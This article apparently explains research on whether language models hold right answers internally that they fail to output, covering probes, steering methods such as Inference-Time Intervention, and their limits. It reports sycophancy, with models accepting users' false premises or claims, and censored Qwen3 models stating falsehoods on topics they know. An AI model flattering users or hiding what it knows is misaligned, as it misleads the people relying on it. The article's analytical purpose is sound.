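# Should Developers Intervene Internally When a Model Knows Better Than It Says?

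## What does it mean for a model to know better than it says?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes give a wrong answer to a question that they can answer correctly. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek-V3.2 to describe the features that Tesla's Model S introduced "when it first launched in 2008". The car actually reached customers in 2012. The model pointed out the error and added that the car Tesla launched in 2008 was the Roadster. The researchers then put the same sentence inside a work request, in which the user was writing a literature review, wanted formal prose in LaTeX (a typesetting format), and told the model to keep to exactly what the request outlined. This time the model didn't correct the date, and wrote about the public debut of the Model S prototype in 2008.

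The model's weights, the permanent numbers that store what it learned in training, did not change between the two requests. So the information behind the first reply was still in the model somewhere, but it did not reach the second reply. Unlike an ordinary user, anyone who runs a model on their own machines can look at the numbers it computes on its way to an answer and change them before the answer comes out.

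### From text to answer

A language model turns each token, which is a word or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta used in much of this research, has 32 layers. Each layer computes something from a token's current list and the lists for earlier tokens, then adds the result to the current list. The list at a given layer and token position is called an activation. Researchers often use "the model's state" to mean the activation that the next token will be predicted from.

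After the last layer, the model computes an output score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It multiplies each number in the final state by the corresponding weight in a list stored for that token, then adds up the products. In the simplest setting, the model outputs the token with the highest logit, appends it to the text and repeats the process. It therefore doesn't output the right answer if another token has even a slightly higher logit.

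A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. To build one, researchers collect activations from many answers, mark each answer right or wrong, and fit weights so that the weighted sum of the activations is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. The model never receives the probe's output. If the probe also works on answers it wasn't fitted on, the activations contain a correctness signal, which is information that predicts whether an answer is correct. Output scores can also contain such a signal.

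Researchers usually grade a signal of this kind by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For example, if a probe scores three right answers at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two wrong ones at 0.7 and 0.2, the right answer scores higher in four of the six right-wrong pairs, so the AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67.

Steering means changing activations while the model runs. In its commonest form the developer picks a direction *d*, a list of numbers as long as the state, and adds a multiple of it:

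h′ = h + α·d

Here α is the steering strength. A common way to compute *d* is to average the activations over examples that show the wanted behaviour and subtract the average over examples that don't.

### A model with two numbers

Real states have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how all this fits together, and how it goes wrong. Take the state h = (2, 1), and let the score for the right answer over the wrong one be

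−1·h₁ + 1.5·h₂ = −2 + 1.5 = −0.5

The score is negative, so the model answers wrongly. A developer then fits a probe that uses only h₂ and favours the right answer whenever h₂ is above 0.5. In this state h₂ is 1, so the probe favours the right answer even though the model outputs the wrong one.

The developer steers by adding 0.5 to h₂, which makes the state (2, 1.5). The score rises to −2 + 2.25 = 0.25, and the model now answers correctly. But the same state also feeds other decisions. Suppose one of them, unrelated to the question, has the score 1·h₁ − 1.6·h₂. The change moves that score from 0.4 to −0.4, so this decision flips too.

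A smaller push would not have helped, because the answer flips only once the developer adds more than a third to h₂, and the unrelated decision has already flipped at a quarter. Pushing in another direction is no better in practice. Any shift that corrects the answer without changing the unrelated decision has to be longer than the state itself, and it makes h₂ negative, so the probe would favour the wrong answer. This happens because both decisions depend heavily on h₂, in opposite ways.

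A state with thousands of numbers leaves more room, so clashes this bad need not be common, but overlap does occur in real models. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, wrote out the same arithmetic for eight open models with 1 to 8 billion weights. Because the weight lists of different tokens are not at right angles to each other, a push toward the right answer's token also changes its rival's score. In 7% to 16% of the failures they studied, the rival stayed ahead even after they raised the right answer's support to the level typical of the model's successes.

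### A thin sense of "know"

The probe in the toy model detects a number above a threshold, and it would be odd to call that knowledge in any rich sense. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) gave the word a measurable meaning by comparing how often a probe could tell true answers from false ones with how often the model itself produced a true answer. For LLaMA-7B, an early open model, the paper reported a 40% difference in the probe's favor, known as a knowledge-output gap, on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed around common misconceptions. Some of the gap comes from the comparison itself, because a probe judging ready-made answers can get half of them right by guessing, whereas the model has to come up with the answer. Researchers have since proposed stricter measures of hidden knowledge.

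*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) tests for knowledge without a probe. It counts a model as knowing an answer only if the model gives that answer under a neutral prompt. By this test, a model knows better than it says if it answers 18 − 12 = 6 when asked neutrally but agrees with a user who believes the answer is 5. What a model says can also be unclear. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) labels replies phrase by phrase, on the grounds that a single label per reply hides how a model pushes back.

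In this thin sense, a model knows an answer if it carries information from which somebody can recover it. Tree rings carry information about past rainfall in the same way, though the tree has no beliefs about rain. Ruscio and Thompson warn against treating what they can decode as a belief. They used three methods to read the right answer from the middle layers. Each method found it in between 23% and 43% of failures, depending on the model, but all three found it together in only 10% to 16%. If reading an answer out meant that the model believed it, the model's beliefs would depend on which method was used. The thin sense also leaves open the difference between truthfulness, which is saying what is true, and honesty, which is saying what one believes.

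### Four sources of the gap

A model can contain a signal for the right answer and still answer wrongly, for different reasons. The most innocent is that the signal gets lost at the last step. For example, when a model is asked for a person's birthplace, the right city can be available in its middle layers, but another city scores slightly higher at the output, even though nobody has pressured the model. Ruscio and Thompson found that common words start with an advantage. In 67% to 82% of failures, the model's average state already favoured the wrong word it went on to choose. But removing the direction associated with word frequency corrected only 2% to 5% of the failures, so this advantage is at most part of the explanation.

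In *The Shape of Wisdom*, Rana (2026) calls an error a near miss if the model answers an open question wrongly but picks the right answer from four choices in at least three of the four orders tested. Near misses made up between 52% and 60% of wrong answers in three of his four models. He could distinguish them from real gaps in knowledge by measuring how close the model's internal state lay to the right answer compared with other answers, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.82. Using the model's confidence in its own reply gave only 0.49 to 0.66. However, a developer must already know the right answer to use the closeness measure.

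Pressure from the task or the user can also override the signal, as in the Model S case. That case is not unusual. In early 2026, Chen and colleagues tested eight models on false claims that each model had corrected when asked directly. Depending on the model, 19% to 90% of those claims went uncorrected in at least one of up to ten work-style framings.

A model that gives in to social pressure looks similar from outside, but it may be responding to new information more than flattering the user. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue for this explanation. They added false claims to multiple-choice questions that recent OpenAI and Anthropic models had answered correctly, and the models often switched to the false answer. The models switched even more readily when the claim came from an apparently credible outside source than when it came from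 the user. Telling a model that only a private grader would see its answer made little difference. Revising an answer in light of new information is a useful habit, but here the models seem to apply it to information that deserves little weight.

The habit of deferring to users is hard to remove without side effects. In a further comparison that mixed right and wrong suggestions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 took up the user's suggestion in 78% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 21%. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates were 98% and 27%, so the firmer model was also harder to correct. However, *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that in smaller and older models, a user's stated opinion sways the answer regardless of the expertise the user claims. Perhaps models treat a user's credentials differently from an outside source's track record, or perhaps newer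 models respond differently from older ones.

Sometimes training suppresses an answer the model has. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3 models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, on topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The models often stated falsehoods but occasionally answered the same question correctly, which is evidence that they had the facts. The researchers picked the questions on which one of the models did worst, so the results don't measure how often Qwen3 misleads people in general, but they do show that a developer can create a gap between what a model knows and what it says on purpose.

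A model may also have good reason to withhold what it knows. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, lists harm minimization among the values that should guide the company's models. A model that follows such guidance will not explain how to make a nerve agent, even if its activations encode every step. Someone using a probe to look for the missing answer could mistake this refusal for a failure.

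This makes the signal hard to act on, because a probe can detect that a model has the right answer but not why the model didn't give it. That reason matters, since helping a model produce a birthplace it failed to recall is different from making it give a poison recipe it withheld. Even a single case can be hard to classify. The user who wanted the literature review asked the model to keep to what the request outlined, so the second reply could be seen as a failure of accuracy or as compliance with that instruction.

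### Reading and writing

Reading a signal from a model's activations doesn't guarantee that editing them will change its answer. A probe may pick up a signal that the model never uses, in which case editing that signal has no effect. The only way to find out is to edit it and check whether the answer changes.

Rana did this with short factual questions. For each answer, such as Argentina, he averaged the model's states on all the questions it had answered that way. On questions the model had answered wrongly, he then moved its state by the average for the right answer minus the average for the wrong one. Late in the network this produced the right answer in 83% to 97% of cases, compared with 2% to 4% for a random move of the same length. It almost never worked in roughly the first half of the network, although the answer was already partly readable before moves began to work. In Llama-3.1-8B,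 one layer before that point, he could identify the model's answer from its state 32% of the time, several times the rate expected by chance.

In the same experiment, interventions moved the model to an arbitrary third answer in 82% to 95% of cases, and from a right answer to a different one in 68% to 89%. The method can therefore introduce errors as well as correct them. Which it does depends on the chosen target, and Rana chose his targets using the answer key. A successful intervention also doesn't always lead to a correct full answer. When Ruscio and Thompson raised the support for the right first token, again with the answer known, the model began correctly in 83% to 93% of the cases it had originally failed, but gave a correct full answer in only 31% to 38%.

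Developers have two older tools, neither of which changes activations directly. They can change the prompt, for instance by adding an instruction to check the user's facts. The model processes that instruction like any other text, so it may have too little effect on the answer. They can also change the weights by fine-tuning, which is further training. Fine-tuning alters the model for every later request until somebody trains it again or restores the old copy, whereas a developer can switch steering off by setting α to zero. Casademunt and colleagues tried all of these methods on the censored Qwen models. Putting examples of truthful answers in the prompt and fine-tuning for honesty were among the methods that most reliably drew out true statements, but steering was not. Probes did well at the separate task of flagging false statements. No method eliminated false statements completely.

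### What a decision has to weigh

Suppose a probe indicates one answer and the model is about to give another. Whether the developer should change the model's internal state so that its output matches the probe depends a good deal on how often the probe is right when the two disagree, which a high average score does not reveal. It also depends on the share of wrong answers the change corrects (the correction rate) and the share of right answers it makes wrong (the disruption rate). The net effect of these two rates depends on how often the model was wrong to begin with. An intervention that corrects 30% of wrong answers and breaks 10% of right ones is a clear gain for a model that is wrong half the time, since out of 100 answers it corrects 15 and breaks 5. For a model that is wrong a tenth of the time, the same intervention corrects 3 and breaks 9.

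Intervening internally could also change other decisions that depend on the same numbers, like the unrelated one in the toy example, and a corrected output could hide a fault that is still in the weights. A better prompt, further training or a plain "I don't know" might solve the problem with less risk. Developers who trained a model to censor Tiananmen could use the same method to tighten the censorship, and they too might call the result correct. Users who read the answer also have no way to tell that anyone changed it.

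## How strong is the evidence that the right answer is inside the model?

Li and colleagues' comparison gave the probe the easier task. A fairer test uses the model's outputs and the probe to score the same candidate answers, as Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) do in *Inside-Out*. They measure the model's knowledge of a question as the share of right-wrong answer pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score, much like an AUROC computed within that question. The score can come from the model's outputs, such as the probability that it writes the answer, or from a probe on its activations. By this definition, a model has hidden knowledge if the probe ranks more pairs correctly than any output-based score does.

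Say the question is where the Empire State Building stands, and there are two right answers ("NYC" and "New York City") and three wrong ones. With invented scores, the two rankings might look like this:

| Rank | By output probability | By probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chicago | NYC |
| 2 | NYC | Chicago |
| 3 | Boston | New York City |
| 4 | New York City | Boston |
| 5 | Newark | Newark |

Output probability ranks "NYC" above Boston and Newark but "New York City" above only Newark, so it orders 3 of the 6 pairs correctly. The probe ranks "NYC" above all three wrong answers and "New York City" above two, so it orders 5 of 6 correctly, which is 67% more.

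The researchers put about 1,700 questions to each of three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights, asking who somebody was married to, who wrote a book, which company made a product, or which label represented a musician. Each model produced 1,000 answers per question, and another language model graded them. The probe beat the best output score by 40% on average, but the gain varied widely, from 57% for Google's Gemma and 48% for Mistral to only 14% for Meta's Llama. In a smaller test of Qwen3-32B, the gain was 12.5%. The researchers kept the people and companies in the probe's training questions separate from those in the test, so the probe could not have scored well just by memorising facts.

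One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its code with a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76, "Volvo" 0.012 and "Volvo Buses" almost nothing. Output probability ranked the correct answer above the wrong one in 3 of the 8 pairs. The probability of "True" when the model was asked whether each answer was true did so in 5, and the probe did so in all 8. Yet the probe's highest score, for "Volvo Buses", was only 0.465. A developer who accepted only answers that the probe rated more likely right than wrong would have rejected every candidate, including both correct ones.

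In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not written it once in 1,000 attempts, and the researchers had to add it to the list by hand. This is remarkable evidence of hidden knowledge, but it is less useful in practice. Choosing the answer the probe ranked highest among those each model produced raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. With the missing right answers added, accuracy rose to 32.0%, but a developer who could add them would not need the probe. A perfect judge of the answers the models produced would have reached 44.3%, so the probe also ranked wrong answers above many right ones that the models had produced.

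### Evidence without a probe

Probes might create the effect they measure. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) looked for the effect using only models' outputs, which also let them test commercial models whose activations outsiders cannot see. To check whether a model had stored each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, they showed it the article up to the point where the fact appears and had it supply the missing name or date. They then asked ordinary questions about the same fact, in two phrasings and in both directions (where did Oasis play their first gig, and which band played its first gig at that venue?).

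GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts by this test, but they failed to recall between 26% and 34% of them without reasoning first. The test for recall was strict, since a model had to get all four questions right. Still, models could often recognise an answer in a multiple-choice list when they could not produce it themselves. When they were allowed to reason before answering, they recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but missed.

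So the gap isn't limited to small models or to probes. However, a fact stored in the weights may not be present in the activations while the model is answering wrongly. The article text may bring out something that the question alone doesn't. Internal correction needs a signal that is present during the failing request, and we can confirm that only by examining the activations.

### Where the signal sits

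Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, let four open models answer freely and fitted probes at different points in the text to predict whether the answer was right. The probes worked best at the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". For one Mistral model on trivia questions, the probes' AUROC was 0.76 at the end of the question, 0.85 at the answer and 0.71 at the last token of the reply, while the best score based on outputs reached 0.75. For a Llama model, the probes' advantage over outputs was smaller, at 0.83 against 0.79.

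The signal is strongest after the model has written "Hartford", but a correction has to happen before then. The earlier signal, at the end of the question, can at best indicate whether the model is likely to get the question right, because there is no answer yet to judge.

The signal also transfers poorly between tasks. The researchers fitted each probe on one of ten datasets and tested it on the others. Most probes did better than chance, but they rarely did better than the output scores alone unless the two tasks needed similar skills, as two sets of factual questions do. A probe fitted on trivia may therefore add nothing when the same model does arithmetic or classifies the tone of a film review.

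On questions like those it was trained on, though, the probe could be very useful. Orgad and colleagues had a model answer each question 30 times and used the probe to choose among the answers. For some kinds of error, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points. It rose most where the model showed no preference for the right answer across its 30 attempts, and hardly at all where the model was already mostly right.

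### The model that always answered YES

A small model called Qwen3-0.6B appears to show an extreme case of hidden knowledge. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked it 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. Half of the conclusions did, and the other half contained one change that broke the logic, usually a negation. The model answered YES every time, so it scored 50%. A probe on its activations separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.96, even for argument structures that the researchers had left out when fitting it.

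But much of this information had reached the output. The model answers YES whenever its margin, the logit for YES minus the logit for NO, is above zero. The margin tended to be higher for valid conclusions, and ranking the conclusions by it gave an AUROC of 0.89 without a probe. However, the margin was also above zero for invalid conclusions, so the model answered YES to those too.

The remedy is to raise the threshold for a YES. Suppose a valid conclusion has a margin of 3.5 and an invalid one 2.5. With the threshold at zero, both get a YES. With the threshold at 2.93, roughly the value the researchers arrived at, only the valid one does. Raising the threshold increased accuracy from 50% to 81% on argument structures that weren't used to choose it. Setting it at the median margin worked equally well and required knowing only that half the conclusions were valid. Putting four worked examples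 in the prompt gave 81.4% accuracy, mostly because it lowered all the margins while largely preserving their order.

The probe's lead over the margin also shrank as the models got larger, from 0.076 in AUROC at 0.6B to 0.010 at 4B and 0.008 at 8B. The 8B model's written answers were right only 84.8% of the time, against 93.2% for the 4B model, largely because 113 of the 8B model's 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. Reading its answers from the margin instead, with a fitted threshold, raised its accuracy to 94.2%.

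Villuri and colleagues then tried the more usual setting, in which a model writes its own answer and a probe predicts whether it is correct. Ten features visible in the text, such as length, format and completeness, predicted correctness as well as the probe did, with an AUROC of 0.870 against the probe's 0.856 when the correctness labels came from keyword matching. When the labels came from two stronger language models, the visible features of the 4B model's answers scored 0.947 and the probe scored 0.818. These models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which a reader can spot without access to activations.

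None of this refutes *Inside-Out*. Gekhman and colleagues measured how the answers were ordered, and moving a threshold doesn't change the order. Their candidates were short names of the same kind, so length and format should reveal little about which answer is right. They also compared the probe with the model's own true-or-false judgement of each answer, and the probe still did better. The YES experiment does show that a misplaced threshold can cause a large gap between probe and behaviour, at least when the model has to choose between two words. A researcher who reports such a gap without checking the output scores has not ruled out this explanation.

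### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Villuri and colleagues use this check as a diagnostic when a model's answers are no better than chance. They compare how well the model's output scores and the probe each rank right answers above wrong ones.

| Diagnosis | Output scores | Probe | What it implies for a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | Rank well | Ranks well | Move the threshold or improve the prompt; no access to activations needed |
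| Concealed | Near chance | Ranks well | A new threshold won't help; the developer has to reach the activations |
| Absent | Near chance | Near chance | There is no signal to recover, so the answer has to come from somewhere else |

A test like this is useful only if it sometimes finds nothing. To check, the researchers described an ant moving around a grid and asked the model whether it ended up at a given position. Every wrong position was the true endpoint of some other path, so the position alone gave no clue. For paths of four to six moves, the 0.6B model's output scores reached an AUROC of 0.54 and the probe only 0.58. The model had not worked out the answer, and the probe correctly found little. For paths of two or three moves, the figures were 0.59 and 0.70, a faint signal that was stronger inside the model than at the output.

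One result fits none of the three diagnoses. When Qwen3-4B had to answer the logic questions with arbitrary letters instead of YES and NO, its output scores in one arrangement had an AUROC of 0.03, which means their ranking was almost perfectly backwards. Moving the threshold can't fix that, but a developer who noticed could reverse the ranking.

Of the three, only concealment gives a developer a reason to work on activations before trying something simpler. Concealment accounted for very little in the logic task. It may account for more in factual recall, given the gaps that Gekhman and colleagues found, but those gaps ranged from 12.5% to 57% across four models, so each model needs its own check. The threshold also needs checking, because one fitted to a particular phrasing of the question worked less well on others, with accuracy as low as 63% where the margins had shifted most.

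### Recall is not truth

A probe can separate right from wrong answers without detecting truth. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that such a probe mostly detects whether the model is recalling something. Recall and correctness usually go together. If a model has learned nothing about an obscure person, its guess at her birthplace is probably wrong, and its activations show that it has little to recall. But Barack Obama's name appears near "Chicago" in a great deal of text. A model that says he was born in Chicago, when he was born in Honolulu, is recalling a strong association it learned, so the probe could classify the answer as correct.

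The researchers tested this with 12,293 short factual prompts. For each wrong answer, they stopped later tokens from drawing on the tokens that named the subject and measured how much the model's output changed. If the output changed more than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as based on an association with the subject. In Llama-3-8B, 1,406 errors were of this kind and 7,381 were not.

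The best probe tested distinguished correct answers from unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.93. For associated errors, its AUROC was only 0.69, and the probability of the answer token did no better than guessing, at 0.49. Results for Mistral were similar, at 0.92 and 0.63 for the same probe. So the activations contain some information about truth that the output probabilities lack, but at 0.69 the probe still ranks an associated error above a correct answer in nearly a third of pairs.

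Associated errors made up only 16% of Llama's mistakes, but they cluster on well-known subjects. Among the subjects with the most Wikipedia readers, 14% of all answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated ones, compared with 1% and 94% among the least-read subjects. If people mostly ask about well-known things, a developer will meet the harder kind of error more often than the overall count suggests. The same overlap appeared when researchers trained the model to decline questions it would get wrong. It learned to decline 82% of those that led to unassociated errors but only 33% of those that led to associated ones.

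This finding conflicts less with *Inside-Out* than it first appears to. Cheang and colleagues' probe rated one answer per question, so it could do well by detecting which questions the model knew little about. That shortcut doesn't help in ranking several answers to the same question, because the model's knowledge of the subject is the same for all of them. A developer who wants to replace one answer with another needs a probe that can rank answers this way, and a probe's success at flagging doubtful replies is only weak evidence that it can.

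### Readable but still missed

Ruscio and Thompson found that a model is not necessarily close to giving the right answer when a probe can read that answer in its middle layers. They paired failures in which the right answer was readable with failures in which it wasn't, so that the right answer trailed its rival by about the same amount in both. They then raised the right answer's support to the level typical of the model's successes. The readable failures recovered less often than the others in all eight models, by 7 to 16 percentage points, although in three models the difference could have been due to chance.

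The wording of the prompt could affect whether the right answer got enough support. For a few dozen facts per model, the researchers found one prompt format that produced the right answer and another that didn't. They copied the state from the successful run into the failing one about three-quarters of the way through the network and let the remaining layers run. This produced the right first token in 56% to 89% of cases. Copying from a successful run on a different question did so in at most 12%, so the copied state carried information about that particular fact.

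These measurements are easy to get wrong. In an earlier version of the study, the code rescaled the final state twice before computing output scores from it. For one Qwen model, the resulting scores matched the model's own top choice only 16% of the time. Ruscio and Thompson had concluded that raising the right answer's support almost never worked in that model, and from this that models fell into different types. In the corrected experiment, which also used different prompts, it worked in 91% of failures, and they withdrew the claim about types. A quick comparison of the reconstructed scores with the model's real output would have exposed the mistake.

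### Information the model never uses

In the two-number model from earlier, the probe read h₂, which had a weight of 1.5 in the answer. If that weight were zero, the probe would be just as accurate, but steering along h₂ would no longer change the answer.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that, on questions a model had answered wrongly, a probe on the last layer picked the right value 73.9% of the time, where guessing would give about 2%. It treats this as support for the idea that the information was present but not used. That may be so, but Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) use an example in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* to show why the probe's accuracy can't settle it. Suppose the right answer is 0 or 1 with equal chance. The model's score for 0 is always 0, and its score for 1 is −2 when the right answer is 0 and −1 when it is 1. The model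 always answers 0 because that answer always has the higher score, so it is wrong whenever the right answer is 1, yet a probe on its state can be right every time. The right answer can also be read from the score for 1, so the information reached the output even though the model never chose 1.

They also tried the comparison on a real model, Pythia-1.4B, which had to remember which task went with which name. On 193 errors, a classifier fitted to the final state found the right task 14.0% of the time, compared with 18.1% for one fitted to the output scores. The test detected no advantage for the state, but with only 20 training examples per task, it was too small to rule out a modest one.

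Different controls rule out different mistakes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, notes that a probe may detect something merely correlated with its target, as word frequency is with part of speech, and that a flexible enough probe can find patterns in noise. Testing on new people, companies or argument structures guards against memorised facts. Fitting a second probe to random labels shows how much the procedure finds without true labels. When Ruscio and Thompson did this, the second probe marked 10% to 15% of failures as readable, against 27% to 31% for the real one. The real probe had therefore found something, but the control reached between a third and a half of its rate.

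When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises and left only the conclusion, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.82, which means much of its success came from how plausible the conclusion sounded. Where the invalid conclusion used the same words in swapped roles, the AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.59, so in those cases the probe had depended on the premises.

None of these controls shows whether the model uses the signal. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Decodability is Not Causality* for a published truth probe on Gemma-2-9B. They split the model's activations into thousands of components, called features, and ranked them twice, by how much the probe relied on them and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only about 12% of the top features were the same in both rankings. Removing 16 of these shared features flipped the model's true-or-false answer in 13% of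 cases, and removing 54 flipped it in 27%. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped the answer in about 6% of cases, and removing random features flipped it in 1%.

A signal may affect a model's answers without making them more accurate. In a sample of 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from true to false and only 4 from false to true, but accuracy did not improve. A developer could easily mistake this way of controlling answers for a way of correcting them.

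### What a developer may infer from a high score

A probe's high AUROC on new questions of the same kind is good evidence that the activations differ between right and wrong answers to such questions, where "right" means what the people who labelled the training examples took it to mean. It is evidence of hidden knowledge only if the probe also separates right from wrong answers better than the output scores and the visible text do. To show that the model uses the signal, a developer needs to change it and compare the effect with that of a random change. If the questions concern well-known subjects, the test should include plausible wrong answers strongly associated with those subjects, because an average dominated by obscure names will greatly overstate how well the probe does on them.

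A probe's usefulness for correction depends on how often it is right when it disagrees with the model, which can be roughly calculated for Qwen3-4B from Villuri and colleagues' figures. The model got 93.2% of the 1,200 logic questions right and the probe got 95.0%. The probe was right on 52 of the 82 questions the model got wrong, so to reach 95.0% overall it must have been wrong on about 30 that the model got right. That makes it right in only about 63% of disagreements. A developer who overruled the model at every disagreement would correct 52 answers and spoil about 30, for a net gain of about 22 in 1,200, provided that every attempt to change the model's answer succeeded.

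## Does steering toward the correctness signal correct the answers?

Many attempts to change an answer fail, and some make correct answers wrong. Researchers still compare newer methods with Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), which Li and colleagues introduced in the paper that reported the 40% gap in LLaMA-7B.

### Inference-Time Intervention

ITI changes the output of attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. LLaMA-7B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers. Li and colleagues fitted a separate probe to every head, using 5,918 TruthfulQA answers labeled true or false. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best reached 83.3% accuracy on answers outside its training set. They changed only the K heads with the most accurate probes, 48 in their main setting.

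Each chosen head needs a direction, θ. The researchers averaged the head's output over true answers and subtracted the average over false ones. They also measured how much the output normally varies along θ, as a standard deviation σ. While the model writes, ITI adds α·σ·θ to the head's output at every token. If z is the output of a head and Q is the matrix that converts it to the length of the model's state x, the attention step of a layer becomes

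x′ = x + Σᵢ Qᵢ(zᵢ + α·σᵢ·θᵢ)

where i runs over the layer's heads and θ is zero for heads outside the chosen set. The main setting used α = 15. That moves each chosen head 15 standard deviations toward the "true" side, far outside the values it normally produces in that direction. The added numbers are the same for every question, so a developer can also store them in the weights.

Two language models judged whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. The main score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't score well by always replying "I have no comment". When the researchers used 5% of the questions to find the directions, ITI raised LLaMA-7B's score from 30.5% to 43.5%. But prompting alone, with example answers from a similar share of the questions, raised it to 49.5%, and combining the two methods raised it to 51.4%.

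Dividing the score by the share of true answers gives the share that were informative. With ITI, that share fell from about 97% to 89%. The examples in the prompt made the model about as truthful as ITI did (49.5% against 49.1%), and nearly all its answers still counted as informative. So ITI scored lower than the prompt examples almost entirely because more of its answers were uninformative. Li and colleagues found the same trade-off when they varied α, the steering strength. Increasing it led to more replies of "I have no comment".

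Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, improved the most, with its score doubling from 32.5% to 65.1%. The researchers used half the questions to find the directions and the other half to test them, then swapped the halves. They also measured how often each model gave a truthful answer the highest probability in a list of candidates. That share rose only from 27.8% to 31.9% for Alpaca, and from 25.7% to 25.9% for LLaMA-7B in the comparison with prompting. ITI therefore changed what the models wrote much more than it changed which answer they rated most likely.

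The effect carried over modestly to other question sets. With directions and settings from TruthfulQA, LLaMA-7B's multiple-choice accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on real Google queries, from 89.6% to 91.1% on trivia and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects. Making the model more evasive would not by itself have produced these gains, because the model had to rank answers.

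Newer models leave less room for improvement. Sun (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave true and informative answers to 61% and 76% of TruthfulQA questions without any intervention. Sun rebuilt ITI for the Llama model and tried four strengths on 100 questions. The best strength scored 56%, two questions fewer than the 58% without steering, and the unsteered score itself varied between 58% and 61% from run to run. Sun tried no strength above 5, so the test rules out a large gain only at mild settings. Scores from different papers are also hard to compare because they depend on the judge. When Sun had three language models judge the same unsteered answers, they passed 61%, 51% and 39% of them.

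### A good probe can be a poor guide for steering

Li and colleagues also tried steering along the probe's weights. At its best strength, this raised LLaMA-7B's score from 30.5% to only 34.8%, while steering along the difference between the averages raised it to 42.3%. Steering in a random direction gave 31.2%.

To see why, suppose the state has only two numbers, h₁ and h₂. Right and wrong answers differ on average by 2 in h₁ and by 1 in h₂, but h₁ varies much more for unrelated reasons, with a variance of 16 compared with 1 for h₂. The best linear probe divides each difference by the variance, which gives weights of 2/16 = 0.125 for h₁ and 1/1 = 1 for h₂, so it relies almost entirely on h₂. Now suppose the model's answer depends on h₁. A push of length 1 along the probe's weights moves h₁ by 0.12, while a push of the same length along the difference between the averages moves it by 0.89,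 about seven times as far.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between these two. They computed

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

and scaled the result to length 1. Here Δμ is the difference between the averages, Σ records how the activations vary within each group, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction close to the best probe, and a large one gives Δμ itself. To be fair to each direction, the researchers compared them at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept (truthfulness or sentiment), steering worked best closer to Δμ than probing did.

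Steering along a probe's weights may therefore fail for a reason that has little to do with what the model knows. The results of *Detection Without Correction* (2026) probably reflect this in part. The study added the probe's direction at one layer and one position in seven models with up to 7 billion parameters, and it corrected none of their false answers at any of six strengths. But most of these were older models without instruction training, and some may have had no right answer to give.

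A better direction doesn't guarantee success either. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes seven attempts to steer models that pass their state through the same layers several times. The methods included steering along the probe's weights or the difference between the averages, and adding small networks trained to favour right answers. All changed the outputs, but none consistently raised the success rate on new questions. One add-on's reward rose steadily in training, but it did no better on 12 new tasks than a random push of the same size. The tests were small, so they could have missed a modest gain.

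### Getting a model to correct its user

Steering has worked better when a model fails to mention an error it could point out. Chen and colleagues, whose Model S example opened this subject, wrote 300 requests built on false premises, such as one for a summary of Einstein's Nobel Prize speech on relativity (he won for the photoelectric effect). In their tests, 19% to 90% of the false claims went uncorrected, but a claim counted as uncorrected if a model missed it in even one of ten framings, so the rate for a typical request is lower. In a separate comparison, GPT-5.1 accepted 30% of the premises outright when they appeared in a full work-style request, against 0.7% when they stood alone.

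The researchers then examined Qwen3.5-9B's internal activations on 134 false premises that it had corrected when they were presented alone but not when they were part of a work request. At the tokens of the false claim, the activations were nearly identical in the two cases, with a cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two directions agree) above 0.99 at every layer. How improbable the model rated those tokens also hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.96 between the two cases. The model therefore still processed the claim as usual when it was part of a work request.

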